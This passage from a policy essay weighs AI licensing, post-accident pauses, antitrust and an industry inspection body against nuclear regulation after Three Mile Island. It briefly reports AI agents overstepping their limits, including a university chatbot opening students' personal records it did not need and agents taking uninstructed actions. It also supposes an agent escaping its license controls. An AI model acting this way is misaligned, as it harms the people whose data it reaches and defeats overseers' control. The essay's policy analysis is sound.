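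The time-limited pause looks like the best of the three for this accident, as long as the agency orders the obvious fixes in the first week. The pause could cover only new licenses for models that can change critical systems. But the most likely response in the United States today is technical fixes alone. President Trump has refused to slow AI development, and a week of failed payments might not change his mind.

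### Limits of the analogy

A reactor can run for 40 years or more, but developers replace frontier models within months. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If a model has a useful commercial life of six months, a six-week delay uses up almost a quarter of it, compared with 0.3 percent of the life of a 40-year reactor. A pause as long as the NRC's could outlast several generations of models, so an inquiry might end up explaining the faults of a model no longer in use. But rapid replacement would also let developers build a lesson into new models long before a nuclear regulator could have finished its backfits.

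An AI model, unlike a reactor, can be stolen by copying a file. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that many advanced models are easy to download, copy and modify, and that AI has uses in almost every part of the economy. Large companies want more such models. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, describes a July letter in favor of open weights whose first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3. A licensing agency could restrict a developer's future releases, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

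Foreign competition mattered less in 1979, because French reactors gave France no advantage that Americans had to fear. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the lead is nine months and Chinese developers don't slow down, a six-month halt to training would use up two-thirds of it. A pause in new licenses would shorten the lead less if research continued, though rivals could still gain customers. An agreement with China would prevent much of this loss, but each side would have to check the other's compliance. The Center for Humane Technology argues that agreements on nuclear weapons became possible only with technology for verifying them, and that governments urgently need an equivalent for AI.

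There is no agreed way to measure how close an AI incident came to catastrophe, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. When a part fails at a reactor, the NRC can estimate the chance that the remaining defenses would also have failed, as it did for the hole at Davis-Besse. To do the same for AI, an agency would need to know which defenses were left and roughly how often each one fails. It would also have to estimate how an AI agent would have behaved with a more harmful goal.

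This gap affects every decision after an accident. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a $1 billion pause would halve the chance that the incident recurs as a catastrophe. The pause is worth $5 billion if that chance was 1 in 1,000 without the pause, but only $5 million if it was 1 in a million. Informed people could easily disagree by that much about the same incident, and neither side could refute the other.

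### The main positions on AI licensing

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early and influential case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option.

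The 2026 incidents strengthen their argument, especially the part about unexpected abilities. The best case for Amodei's version is that it covers training and internal use, where the most serious incident began. He also wants to keep existing liability law, so that obeying the rules would not by itself protect a company from a lawsuit. That would give developers a reason to look for dangers the licensing agency had missed.

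Mowshowitz (2026) supports keeping liability in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. The objection matters for licensing because a license implies that somebody knows what "safe enough" means. The NRC based its standards on decades of engineering and was still wrong about small leaks.

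Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient. They take AI's potential seriously but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on controlling who has them. In the payment accident, a backup system that could process wages and card purchases without AI would have prevented most of the harm, whichever model had failed and whether or not it was licensed. TMI-2 is good evidence for their view, because the containment building held even though the operators, the instruments and the license review had all failed.

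Resilience works less well against harm that people cannot recover from. It also costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and a payment company may not want to maintain a second system that it hopes never to use. Kapoor and colleagues don't propose resilience as the only defense, so their position is compatible with licensing, and the disagreement is over whether resilience or licensing deserves more effort.

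Critics who warn of regulatory capture think the companies would turn a licensing system to their own advantage. David Sacks, a White House adviser, applied the term to Amodei's plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reported in September that Sacks had already challenged the companies to explain why they needed the government's approval to slow down. His best argument is that licensing would benefit large companies, which can afford audits and lawyers that would bankrupt smaller ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The AEC's history also gives some reason to worry that a regulator will come to see the industry's success as its job.

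Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. But Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The difference suggests how much competition limits what one company will do. His plan would also spare companies well behind the frontier, which weakens the charge that it would keep newcomers out. A newcomer that caught up, however, would face the full burden.

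Other critics distrust both AI companies and special rules for them. nuclear-news' *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), a repost of an essay by Matt Stoller, describes a "rule-of-law" approach that would apply ordinary negligence and fraud law to the people who build AI. Courts could do this without waiting for Congress. But they mostly act after harm has occurred, and the NRC's experience suggests that investigators may struggle to prove fault when a developer, its customers and a regulator all contributed to it.

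Those who want to halt training think even Amodei's plan is too weak. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The strongest argument for a halt is that the first serious accident might not be small. The nuclear industry could learn from TMI-2 because the damage stayed inside one building, and a system that learns from accidents is little use if the first one does irreversible harm. Nobody can say how close the 2026 incidents came to catastrophe, so advocates of a halt can also reasonably refuse to assume that they were harmless.

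Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This objection is strong against an American halt without an international agreement, but weaker against a halt that other countries had joined and could verify. Either halt would need a condition for ending, and requiring developers to prove their models completely safe first would amount to a permanent ban.

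### Are AI companies hostages of one another?

Bhardwaj's October 2026 article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, sees in AI the same kind of shared fear that had held INPO together. It argues that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another." If one pushes ahead recklessly or releases a dangerous model without good safeguards, others may follow. A major accident could also damage the whole industry's credibility and bring legal trouble. The article recommends that AI companies learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation, but accepts that government regulation remains essential.

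The argument combines a race with a shared punishment. Fear of being punished for a rival's accident gives a company a reason to help prevent it, but racing that rival gives the company a reason to copy its risks. INPO depended mainly on shared punishment. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so an accident elsewhere caused them trouble without bringing them new customers. After a serious AI accident, the developer's customers could move to a competitor within days. That competitor would have a selfish reason to help prevent the accident only if it expected to lose more from new rules and public distrust than it would gain in sales.

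The balance is hard to judge in advance. OpenAI's troubles in July led Anthropic to search its own records, which suggests that each company's reputation depends partly on the others. Direct competition also does not have to destroy an inspection body. INPO survived the sale of many reactors to competing owners, but by then it was almost twenty years old and had the industry's trust. AI companies would have to build that trust while competing fiercely. Bhardwaj is probably right that they share a danger, but the hostage effect is weaker for them than it was for utilities.

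An AI counterpart to INPO would also need a different kind of inspector. INPO borrows experienced staff from other utilities, but AI companies would not want a rival's engineers studying their training methods. Independent evaluators could do the job. Carson (2026) notes in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in September to give such evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The White House accord signed later that month also promised outside audits. Steinbock (2026) complains in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. INPO could rely on the NRC for enforcement.

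Another weakness is that companies can decline to join. Several new reactor companies have avoided INPO's requests to join, according to Futurism, although a nuclear consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes its oversight as going "well beyond what the NRC does." Developers of downloadable models, or foreign developers, could similarly stay out of an AI body. Insurers, large customers or the licensing agency would have to give them a reason to join.

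In September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers could point to the timing, since the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday, as Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But endorsing the same policy in public does not prove an agreement, and companies generally have a right to ask the government for regulation.

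The suit does not block an AI inspection body. American courts treat agreements among competitors to limit output very harshly, but they usually weigh the benefits of safety standards against any harm to competition. Inspectors can check whether a developer's monitoring works without limiting how much anyone trains or sells. A private agreement to wait 60 days before using each new model would be much riskier, because the companies would be jointly slowing their own products. The wait would be safest if a law or a regulator imposed it.

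Even an ordinary safety body can break antitrust law if competitors control it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable in a case about its boiler safety code. A manufacturer with an executive on the responsible committee had used an opinion from the committee's chairman to portray a rival's safety device as unsafe. An AI body should therefore have independent staff decide on standards and grades, and let smaller developers join on fair terms.

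The threat of a suit could still discourage legitimate cooperation, because private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect triple damages. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suspects that the companies really want relief from competition. Altman's position is the better starting point, since companies can share information about accidents without discussing how fast to build. They could also describe a proposed inspection body to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. A favorable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, but it would reduce the uncertainty without exempting the companies from the law.

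### Choices to settle before an accident

Congress should decide who will investigate a serious AI accident before one happens, so that the choice doesn't depend on whom the investigation might embarrass. The licensing agency should investigate quickly enough to fix urgent faults, but a separate body should examine both the developer and the agency. This body would need the power to compel testimony and a deadline for publishing its findings. Carson wants developers to preserve the logs of serious incidents, including those in internal testing, instead of resetting them. That duty should begin before any investigator arrives, because an AI company could erase the best evidence in seconds.

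Investigators will also miss much if nobody records small failures. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor Anna August (2026) describes a university chatbot that opened students' personal records it did not need. Engineers fixed the problem, but no rule required them to record it. August recommends that developers register frontier models before release and report incidents by a legal deadline, and that independent audits cover testing environments. These measures would be useful even if Congress never created a license, and would give a future agency some of the data it needs to judge how serious an incident was.

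The trigger for a pause is harder to write. If it required deaths or large financial losses, an agency would have had to ignore the attack on Hugging Face. If every uninstructed action counted, the agency might never lift the pause. According to August, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. A reasonable trigger would be serious harm, or an agent's escape from the controls on which its license depended. The first order should cover systems with the same fault, as the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX did, and the agency should have to justify extending it to other models.

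The order that starts a pause should also state the rule for ending it. The agency could require the developer to correct the fault, have an outside tester confirm the correction, and accept interim limits on what the model may do. The pause should expire after a fixed period unless someone other than the licensing agency, such as Congress or a court, agrees to extend it. Because a company could delay the inquiry until the pause expires, the agency should be able to keep restrictions on a developer that withholds evidence while allowing others to resume.

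Models already in use need the most preparation. Switching one off may stop the accident but cause another if hospitals or banks depend on it, much as closing reactors in Tennessee and Alabama led coal plants to run more. A license could require developers to keep an earlier version ready, and require operators of critical systems to rehearse working without the model. After an accident, the agency could first withdraw an agent's permission to change software while leaving it able to answer questions, and switch the model off completely only if that failed. None of this would work for downloaded copies, so before approving the publication of a model's weights, the agency would have to accept that it could never take them back.
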